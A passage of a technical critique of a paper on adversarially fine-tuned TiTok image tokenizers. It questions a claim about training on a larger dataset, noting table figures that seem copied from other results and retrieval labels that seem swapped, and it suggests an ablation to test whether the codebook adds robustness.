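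The paper's further claim that fine-tuning on a larger and more varied dataset generalizes better looks doubtful. In the supporting table, the retrieval figures for ImageNet training match those reported elsewhere in the paper for a smaller TiTok model, while the figures for the larger dataset match those for the main model. The labels of the two retrieval tasks also seem to be swapped. For the main model alone, average accuracy at 2/255 was 55.2% after training on ImageNet and 54.5% after training on the larger dataset.

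None of these experiments isolates the effect of the codebook. Bhagwatkar and colleagues point out that rounding could help in principle, because embeddings that stay close enough to their original positions produce the same tokens. The fine-tuned TiTok models produced much more stable tokens under the label-free attack, but the codebook was the same before and after fine-tuning, so the gain came from the encoder. Adversarially training the same encoders with and without the rounding step, then attacking each whole system, would show whether the codebook itself adds robustness.
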